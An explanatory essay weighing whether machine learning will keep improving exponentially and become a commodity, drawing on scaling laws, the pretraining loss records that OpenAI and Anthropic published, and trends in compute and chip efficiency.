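# Will machine learning keep improving exponentially and become a commodity over the next twenty years?

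## What the claim says and where it comes from

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer program learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It underlies today's chatbots, image generators and coding agents. At the start of 2026, almost a billion people were using such systems in daily life, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts.

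One popular forecast makes two claims about machine learning. The first is that it will become a commodity, meaning that it will be cheap, available from several interchangeable suppliers and usable without specialist skill. The second is that gains will compound, so that capability grows exponentially for about twenty years. People who make the forecast often conflate the two claims, and they use "exponential" for both falling prices and rising abilities.

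Machine learning could become a commodity even if research stalled tomorrow, because firms could still copy today's best models, run them on cheaper chips and sell the service at little more than cost. It could also keep improving exponentially without becoming a commodity, if a handful of laboratories kept doubling the ability of their systems but reserved the best ones for their own staff or very wealthy customers.

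### How developers make and run a model

A current model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple calculating units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. In training, the network processes an example, and an algorithm measures the error in its output and changes the weights slightly to reduce it. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network represents patterns that nobody programmed and can apply them to new material. "Compute" is the computing power needed to train or run a model, and researchers count it in single arithmetic operations (FLOP).

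Pretraining comes first and needs the most data. Developers collect and clean text, images and audio, largely from the internet, and the network learns to predict missing or following pieces of it. This takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips weeks or months, and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task. Developers then refine the model, partly with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful answers or actions. The reward can come from human raters or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer.

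Running the finished model is called inference. A developer pays a large sum for training before it has any customers, then a small amount for inference on each request. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, shift more of the cost to inference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows how these models differ from others with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until it drowns. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and forced each line of the riddle to fit. A reasoning model considered a pencil, a candle and coffee beans in turn, then correctly answered "coffee bean".

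Only someone who holds a model's weights can run it. A closed model stays on its developer's machines, and customers send requests to it over the internet. Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and run it. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

Developers can also transfer ability from one model to another by distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that distillation cannot directly push the best models further, because it needs a teacher that already exists. It therefore favours commoditisation but does little to make improvement compound.

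### Three tests for a commodity

Whether machine learning has become a commodity is best judged partly by the price of a fixed capability, such as translating a contract to a given standard, because the newest model can stay expensive for years while last year's level of performance becomes nearly free. A commodity also has interchangeable suppliers, so buyers can switch between them as a miller can with wheat. Finally, people must be able to use it without specialist skill.

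These tests can give different answers. Mains electricity is cheap and takes no expertise to use, yet many households can buy it from only one company. A model might be cheap and available from ten firms but still need a team of engineers to make it useful to a business. The answer also depends on whether the claim is about using models or building them. Building a leading system is clearly not a commodity, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

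### Exponential, superexponential and logistic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period:

y(t) = y₀ · 2^(t/T)

Here y₀ is the starting value and T is the constant doubling time. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, provides an example. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. In METR's original data, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

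Growth is superexponential when the doubling time itself shrinks. One formula with this property is

y(t) = y₀ · exp[(r/s)(e^(st) − 1)]

where the growth rate starts at r and itself grows at the rate s.

A logistic curve, or S-curve, has a ceiling L:

y(t) = L / [1 + (L/y₀ − 1) · e^(−kt)]

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that this curve solves the equation y′ = k(1 − y/L)y, where y′ is the speed of growth and L is the ceiling. While y is much smaller than L, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the equation is nearly y′ = ky, which describes exponential growth. As y rises towards L, that term shrinks towards zero. The curve climbs fastest at its inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, and then levels off.

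The table follows three quantities that all start at 1 and initially double once per period.

| Periods elapsed | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 64 | 60.2 | 64.0 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 255 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,014 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 3,935 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 985 | 39,590 |
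| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 91,294 |

After six periods, the curve with the lower ceiling is 6% below the exponential, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. The curve with the higher ceiling is still within about 1% of the exponential after ten periods, when the quantity has grown a thousandfold.

Real cases can be worse than this. Sandberg and colleagues describe an S-curve that is exactly exponential until it reaches half its ceiling, and only then begins to slow. Before that point, even an infinite number of perfect measurements would not reveal where it will stop. They also found that people err in the other direction when they fit S-curves to unfinished growth, tending to place the inflection point close to the date of the forecast. Their standing example is oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Production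 kept rising, while a growing number of papers predicted an imminent peak.

Both problems have turned up in the study of AI. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared. They presented this as a sign that the exponential forecasts are fragile, but accepted that exponential growth might well continue. The bias in S-curve fitting would produce just such a recent inflection point. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) gave METR's newer assessment in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and its title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

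It also matters which quantity is growing. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extrapolates the seven-month doubling to 2030, when AI would be roughly 5,000 times "more capable" than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The calculation multiplies the length of the tasks a model can finish. A model that can finish a job 5,000 times as long is not 5,000 times as good at everything, and nobody has a scale for measuring overall ability in that way.

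### Weak and strong compounding

In the weak sense, compounding means that gains multiply one another, not that they make the next improvement arrive sooner. If chips become twice as fast and a new training method needs a third as much arithmetic, a developer gets six times as much out of the same number of chips.

In the strong sense of compounding, better systems help people, or other systems, find the next improvement, so today's gains raise the rate of later ones. This need not produce superexponential growth, because if each discovery is harder than the last, the extra help may only maintain the old pace. Many trends show weak compounding, and a steady exponential trend is not by itself evidence of the strong kind.

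### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil gave the best-known early version of the forecast's first half, the prediction of exponential improvement. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technology evolves by using the products of one stage to build the next, and he offered a simple model of this process for computers. In his model, V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V because engineers use existing computers to design new ones. Knowledge therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which means it grows exponentially. Under the same assumptions, knowledge would grow at a constant rate if engineers designed computers without the help of existing ones.

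Kurzweil then assumed that spending on computation also grows exponentially, which gave him what he called "double" exponential growth. If spending levels off, his equations give only ordinary exponential growth. As evidence, he cited a series of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, in which speed per dollar doubled every three years before 1950 and was doubling every year by the time he wrote.

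Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of a human brain, which he put at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, around 2023, and that the same capacity would cost one cent by about 2037. The capacity of all human brains together would cost $1,000 around 2049 and one cent around 2059. These forecasts are about hardware, which Kurzweil wrote was necessary but not sufficient for intelligence. To develop the software, he favoured scanning the brain in detail and copying its design. Developers have since got much further by training neural networks on text and images.

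Kurzweil agreed that any single method eventually runs into limits, so its progress follows an S-curve. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019. But he argued that innovators replace each exhausted method with a new one, and that the successive S-curves together form a continuing exponential. He counted five such methods in computing, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits.

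Ge and colleagues use similar mathematics but reach a less optimistic conclusion. They treat capability as the product of several technologies, each on its own logistic curve, and prove that the product at first grows exponentially. Its growth rate then declines as each technology passes its inflection point, and progress stops after the last one has done so. In their account, pretraining drove the early growth and reasoning took over from 2024. Sustained exponential growth therefore requires a new breakthrough each time an old one stops producing gains. Kurzweil expects these breakthroughs because they had happened at least four times before and because, he argues, better tools and human ingenuity make the next one more likely. This is a reasonable argument from experience, but past breakthroughs don't guarantee that a new method will arrive on time.

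### Kelly's grid and the democratisation argument

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, focused more on availability. In *A New Kind of Mind*, Kelly (2010) imagined cheap or even free artificial intelligence everywhere that electricity reaches, including in vending machines, shoes and tax returns. He thought the decisive thing would be how widespread it became, even if it did not match a human mind. He also expected its progress to compound, because people would train it by using the web, and a smarter web would attract more people and money, which would make it smarter still. This loop is less direct in current AI. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so any learning from users has to wait until the developer collects their data and trains again.

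Kelly returned to the idea of AI supplied like electricity in a *Wired* essay of October 2014, where he explained why it had become practical. History of Information's *Three Breakthroughs that Finally Unleashed AI on the World* lists his causes as cheap parallel computation, large collections of data and better algorithms. In a later talk, quoted in insideHPC's *How AI can bring on a second Industrial Revolution* (2017), he described a farmer who adds electricity to a hand pump to make an electric pump, then adds AI from a grid to make a smart one. According to Complexity Digest's summary, also titled *How AI can bring on a second Industrial Revolution* (2017), Kelly expected the habit of making things smarter to affect nearly everything people do over the next two decades.

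In 2017 Kartik Hosanagar, a professor at the Wharton business school, and Apoorv Saxena, a product manager at Google, argued that machine learning was becoming "democratised" at every level, from specialised chips and rented cloud computing to free software frameworks, drag-and-drop tools, and marketplaces for algorithms and data. They compared it with web publishing, which had once been a job for specialists but was by then open to anyone with WordPress. They predicted that start-ups would be able to test ideas before raising much money, that training staff would cost less, and that more firms would be able to pursue applications such as drug discovery and weather forecasting. The consultancy Deloitte also predicted that machine learning would become easier, cheaper and faster for businesses to adopt, after a shortage of qualified staff had held it back.

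This forecast is only about commoditisation and does not require exponential growth in ability. It came true, but in a different form. The forecast was that many small firms would train their own models with cheap tools. Instead, a few developers spend very large sums on general models, which everyone else rents or downloads and instructs in ordinary language.

By 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, one of those developers, was making the forecast himself. In a post quoted by Willison, he wrote that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. According to eWeek's summary of the same post, he also tied a model's intelligence to the logarithm of the resources that go into it. On that relation, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. Exponentially growing investment would then bring linear progress on Altman's scale of intelligence,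 even as prices fell.

Fortune (2025) reported that Altman promised "intelligence too cheap to meter" in July of that year. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* reports that he told an infrastructure conference in March 2026 that people would buy intelligence like electricity or water, "from us on a meter". A company that sells by the meter can offer a simple product at a low price, but it does best if its customers have no other supplier, and in a true commodity market they would have others.

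## How computing power and data turn into capability

Neural scaling laws are a more exact counterpart to Altman's claim that intelligence rises with the logarithm of resources. Researchers fit these formulas to the results of many training runs and use them to predict how well a model of a given size will perform after training on a given amount of data. They usually measure performance by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

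*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates how a model's loss is calculated with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tester gives the model "I really like", looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and does the same for every other token in the test text. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A token assigned a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum, one assigned 10% adds 2.30, and one assigned 100% adds nothing.

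### The scaling formula

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) showed that loss falls as a power law in model size, training data and training compute. In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, while details such as the network's width and depth made little difference. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the exponents as 0.076 for model size and 0.095 for data. Doubling a model's size therefore cuts its loss by about 5%, and doubling the data cuts it by about 6%, as long as the other input is plentiful.

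Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (another name for weights) and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Gopher, a later model, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on the same number of tokens.

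Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, revised this advice after training more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They described the loss with one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have, because it couldn't know for certain whether a stranger likes chocolate or cheese. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited model size, and it shrinks towards zero as N grows. B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data, and it shrinks towards zero as D grows. An infinitely large model would still have the full B/D^β, so neither input can make up for a shortage of the other.

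Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget must trade model size against data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways, and all three showed that when model size doubles, the data should roughly double too. They traced much of their disagreement with the 2020 work to the learning-rate schedule, which gradually shrinks the changes a training run makes to the weights. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run, which made training on less data look less effective than it is.

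To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, which was over 7 points higher than Gopher. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports that other groups have since replicated the finding that model size and data should grow together.

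Developers no longer follow the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, because it minimises loss for a given training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model trained on more data costs less to run for every customer. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, put current leading models at up to 100 times past the Chinchilla optimum, meaning they use far more data for their size than the ratio implies.

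### Diminishing returns

A simpler version of the formula, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives in general form, depends on a single input such as compute, C:

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

L∞ is the minimum loss, and any loss above it is reducible. If the exponent α is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase removes about 11% of the remaining reducible loss.

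The exponent makes a large difference. Fits like those of 2020, which had no floor and so applied the power law to the whole loss, give a value near 0.05. In Hoffmann's formula, α and β are close to each other, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses about 0.35 for both. Model size and data each grow as the square root of compute, so the reducible loss falls with compute at half that exponent, about 0.175.

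| Compute multiplied by | Reducible loss left, exponent 0.05 | Reducible loss left, exponent 0.175 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 67% |
| 100 | 79% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 30% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 9% |

Halving the reducible loss takes about a million times the compute with the smaller exponent and about 50 times with the larger one. With either exponent, steady improvement needs exponentially growing inputs. If compute doubles every year, the reducible loss falls by the same percentage every year. If a developer instead adds the same amount of compute every year, compute reaches ten times its first-year level in year 10, but the next tenfold increase takes until year 100.

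A sceptic can reasonably call this diminishing returns, because developers spend exponentially more while the loss slowly approaches a floor it can never pass. Better methods don't necessarily change this. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) cites studies in which most new modelling and optimisation techniques shifted the error by a fixed amount without changing the exponent, so each one gave a single gain but didn't make the error fall faster with scale.

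It is unclear how long the scaling law will hold. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats it as a local empirical model because its slope varies with experimental conditions. Twenty years of growth in compute would take developers far outside the range in which anyone has fitted it.

### Why a small fall in loss can matter

Buyers care about a model's abilities, which can improve greatly when its loss falls only slightly. Suppose that one token in every hundred depends on real understanding, such as the key step in a proof, and that a better model raises its probability of getting those tokens right from 1% to 50%. If its predictions for the other 99, which are mostly grammar and routine phrasing, stay the same, the average loss across all 100 falls by only 0.04.

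OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, makes this reply with the company's own figures. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published on 22 November, gives OpenAI's loss record and proposes that developers use loss to set shared safety limits. The table combines the loss values from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) with the abilities that 杨 (2026) reports for each in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*. The middle column converts each loss into the model's typical probability (a geometric average) for the correct token.

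| Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solving long-open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

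The typical probability rose by ten percentage points between models that could hold an ordinary conversation and models that could solve problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. According to 杨, Pachocki adds that nobody knows the lowest possible loss on this text, and that as the loss approaches this minimum, a small fall brings a larger jump in ability.

This answers the sceptic on one point, since ability can grow quickly while loss improves slowly. It is much less useful for forecasting, because OpenAI matched abilities to losses after seeing what each model could do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Someone who knew that loss would reach 0.60 in 2030 still could not say what the model would be able to do.

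### The loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out text from the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of 24 November, fits two straight lines to this record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Reducing loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.80 would take five years at the earlier rate and less than nine months at the later one.

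Scaling laws do not predict such a bend. When compute grows at a steady exponential rate, each year's fall in loss should be slightly smaller than the last. A steeper fall requires a sudden increase in compute or data, a better method, or a change in how OpenAI measured the loss. The new rate also cannot last long, because a loss of 0.76 falling by 0.156 a year would reach zero in under five years, and the model would then have to predict every token of OpenAI's code with certainty.

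Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own record, written by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 scaling paper. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows loss falling over time. Kaplan praises the measure as a research tool but warns of drawbacks in using it to set limits. The curve runs from Claude 1 to Anthropic's latest internal models, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Each company tests on its own data and in its own units, so a lower loss at one company does not mean a better model, and only the shapes of the two curves can be compared.

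Both companies plotted loss against time. Raschka would have liked to see OpenAI's figures plotted against training compute, which would show whether the newer models learned more from each operation or used more operations. Without that, outsiders have to infer the cause of the bend from other evidence.

### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

A change in measurement could account for part of the pattern. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the graph does not correct for this. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the text is cut into. If one tokenizer cuts a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, the total loss is 225. If a new tokenizer cuts the same passage into 225 longer tokens and the model predicts it equally well, the total stays the same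 but the average rises to 1.00. An uncorrected switch would hide real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the early years look flatter than they were, but it would not produce a steep fall among models that came out two years later.

The test data might also be misleading. OpenAI admits that the test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Another criticism is that the test text is code, which developers have trained recent models on more heavily. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured the loss of 19 open-weight models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection. The three sets of results correlated strongly, and his conclusions changed little whichever set he used. He didn't test OpenAI's models, but his results make it less likely that the choice of code created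 the bend.

Better algorithms and data lower loss, but they have usually arrived gradually. Patel and Han trained small models with combinations of the public methods and public data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. By 2025, better data had cut the compute needed for the same test performance to a twelfth, and better model designs had cut it to a little more than a quarter. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 44 times over six years, or a little under twofold a year. This is substantial, but nothing like a sudden sevenfold acceleration. However, their experiments were tiny by the standards of the leading laboratories. They think better designs mattered mainly because they made much larger training runs workable, and a laboratory that solves a problem that had prevented larger runs could see its loss drop quickly.

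AI assistance would be the most important cause for the twenty-year forecast, because it would be compounding in the strong sense. The best evidence for it comes from Anthropic, where METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR as finding that capabilities have advanced at about twice their earlier rate since October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's research work probably explains most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check that attribution.

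The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), doubts it. OpenAI's models had a similar doubling of pace in 2024, when the company was introducing reasoning models and coding agents were too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's doubling could be the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later. These measures also cover finished models at another company, so they are weak evidence about why OpenAI's pretraining improved. Pachocki himself says the avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come "as soon as 2027", which fits poorly with AI having caused a bend in February 2026.

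Delayed research fits the dates better. Commenting on METR's analysis, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, just after the bend. gw adds that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the previous two years, so it had built up unused ideas and computing power that it could apply in a few large training runs once it fixed the problem. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat".

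The loss record supports this account. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, about equal to the entire fall in METR's fitted line before the bend. Mowshowitz sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Raschka reads the same graph as confirming that pretraining never reached a plateau. GPT-4.5 supports his view, because this larger model had already scored about as well as the later GPT-5.5. OpenAI could evidently reach a lower loss before 2026 by paying for a bigger model, but it did not carry that gain into its next main releases.

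If delayed research is the main cause, the best guide to the underlying pace is the average over the whole period. Loss fell from about 0.99 in 2022 to about 0.76 in 2026, or nearly 0.06 a year. That is more than twice METR's early rate and well under half of METR's later one. If the main cause is a backlog of research, the curve should flatten once OpenAI has used its stored ideas, whereas it should stay steep for longer if the main cause is AI assistance. The steep part so far covers less than a year of releases, which is too little to tell the two explanations apart, and both causes may be at work.

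### What loss leaves out

Models with similar pretraining losses can differ widely in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives them scores of 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best models have recently gained about 16.6 points a year on the ECI, so o3's 22-point lead equals about 16 months of progress. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which takes place after developers measure pretraining loss. Writing out long reasoning before an answer doesn't lower that loss either.

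The same thing happened across the industry. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of its four measures of capability sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, while OpenAI's pretraining loss was barely changing.

Ivanov estimated how much of the progress in open-weight models happens without an improvement in loss. He studied 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and predicted each model's ECI score from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. About half of the progress (35% to 75%) therefore came from something other than better prediction of text. Ivanov isn't sure that the figure holds for the leading closed models.

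Loss can also accelerate without a matching acceleration in measured ability. OpenAI's loss trend accelerated sevenfold in 2026, but ECI and another capability index, MCI, did not break sharply from their trends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that the gap may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

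A model can have a very high loss and still be very capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, though it might be able to do almost any job. A developer could also change the training objective, for instance by having the model predict several tokens at once, which would make its loss hard to compare with earlier figures.

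These gaps weaken the argument from diminishing returns, because developers could keep building more capable systems from pretrained models even if loss stopped falling. Larsen and colleagues think developers could plausibly turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. Kaplan worries that if developers agreed to stop lowering their loss under Pachocki's proposed limits, they would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder and could use the wait to find better ways to train.

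## The growth of computing power and what could limit it

Scaling laws predict steady improvement only if developers keep multiplying their inputs, and developers have done so with compute since at least 2020. *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, gives the rates of growth.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train a frontier language model, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
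| Cost of training a frontier model | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
| Total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |

Training compute has grown fivefold a year because developers spend about 3.5 times as much on a run as they did the year before and get roughly 1.4 times as much arithmetic for each dollar. Measured in doublings, more than three quarters of the growth therefore comes from spending. With a fixed budget, training compute would double about every 1.7 years instead of every five months.

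### How researchers estimate training compute

When a developer publishes a model's number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), the rule 6 × N × D gives the approximate number of operations used to train it. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took about 3 × 10²³ operations. For other models, researchers multiply the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed that the chips reach. For example, 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40% of their peak speed. If the true share was 30%, that estimate would be a third too high. Epoch AI had figures for this share for only 22 models.

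The evidence is weakest for the recent part of the trend. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed models is limited after early 2025, and Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations and that public estimates have typically been too high. The estimated rate also depends on which models researchers count. Epoch AI leaves out two versions of AlphaGo, a program for playing the board game Go, because including them would make growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. A separate fit to data from 2018 onwards gives growth of 4.2 times a year, with a range of 3.7 to 4.6. Growth of four to five times a year until early 2025 is therefore a safer description than a fivefold rate that continues today.

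Chip sales give a more recent picture. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates them from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, comparing each chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. For most of its estimates, the top of the uncertainty range is about twice the bottom. Quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023, when developers rushed to respond to ChatGPT, and growth then settled at 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

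### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Training compute grows when developers use more chips, faster chips or longer training runs. In the data from 2018 onwards, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, chip speed by 1.41 and the length of runs by 1.53. More chips therefore account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for about a third and faster chips for the rest.

Longer runs will soon stop contributing. A developer who starts a run today is committed to today's chips and training methods, while a rival who starts later can use better ones. Suppose that both must finish on the same date. If methods and hardware together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length d achieves an effective compute proportional to

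d · e^(−gd)

A longer training run does more computation, but to finish by a given date it must start earlier, with less efficient hardware and algorithms. The best length is 1/g years, where g is the natural logarithm of the combined yearly improvement in hardware and algorithms. Epoch AI puts progress in algorithms at a factor of 3 a year and in hardware price-performance at 1.35, or about 4.05 together. That makes g 1.40 and the best length 8.6 months. A twelve-month run would achieve no more than a six-month run that started half a year later.

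The estimate ranges from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because the speed of algorithmic progress is uncertain, and faster progress makes the best run shorter. If runs keep lengthening by a factor of 1.4 a year, as they have since 2020, frontier runs would reach the limit around May 2027, though the range for that date begins in August 2025. Once runs stopped lengthening, fivefold growth would slow to about 3.6-fold. To keep up the old pace, developers would have to add chips faster, in one place or across several data centres.

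### How much better chips can get

Performance per dollar improves in jumps. Epoch AI measured it by dividing the combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them. The ratio barely moved from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The 49% average comes from only twelve quarters and has a range of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports slower progress over a longer period, with performance per dollar doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s.

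Part of the growth in the longer record came from calculating with less precise numbers. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, but AI developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little room to go further. The 49% figure is reassuring because it excludes these gains. It is based on speed multiplied by the number of bits, so a chip that only trades precision for speed shows no improvement.

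Memory is improving much more slowly than arithmetic. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, a 2026 study of chips released since the mid-2000s, found that 16-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows about 130-fold in ten years and memory bandwidth only about 8-fold. Faster arithmetic doesn't help a chip that is waiting for data, so the growth in arithmetic speed overstates the benefit for work that moves a lot of data, including much of inference.

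Energy sets a physical limit. By Landauer's principle, a computer that erases one bit of information at room temperature must give off at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. An H100 uses about 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules for an 8-bit operation, roughly a hundred million times as much. Ordinary chips can't close most of that gap, because each operation erases many bits, transistors need extra energy to switch reliably, and the wires between them must charge and discharge. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that conventional chips could become about 200 times as efficient as they were in 2023, when they made the estimate. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 of 2020, a gain of about a third each year. At that pace, a 200-fold improvement would take about nineteen years.

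Engineers have several ideas for getting round the limit. Reversible computers would avoid erasing bits, so Landauer's minimum would not apply. Optical chips would move data as light, and analogue designs would do the arithmetic inside the memory, saving the energy used to move numbers in and out. All of these are still experimental at the scale AI training needs. Manufacturers already stack memory in layers beside the processor, and Google and Amazon design chips solely for AI. Prices could also fall, since Nvidia earns a high margin on each chip. Google's TPU v6e gives about two and a half times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, although the comparison favours Google, which pays close to the cost of production while Nvidia's customers pay the market price. Lower margins would bring a one-time gain rather than continuing growth.

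### Why a few laboratories can outgrow the chip supply

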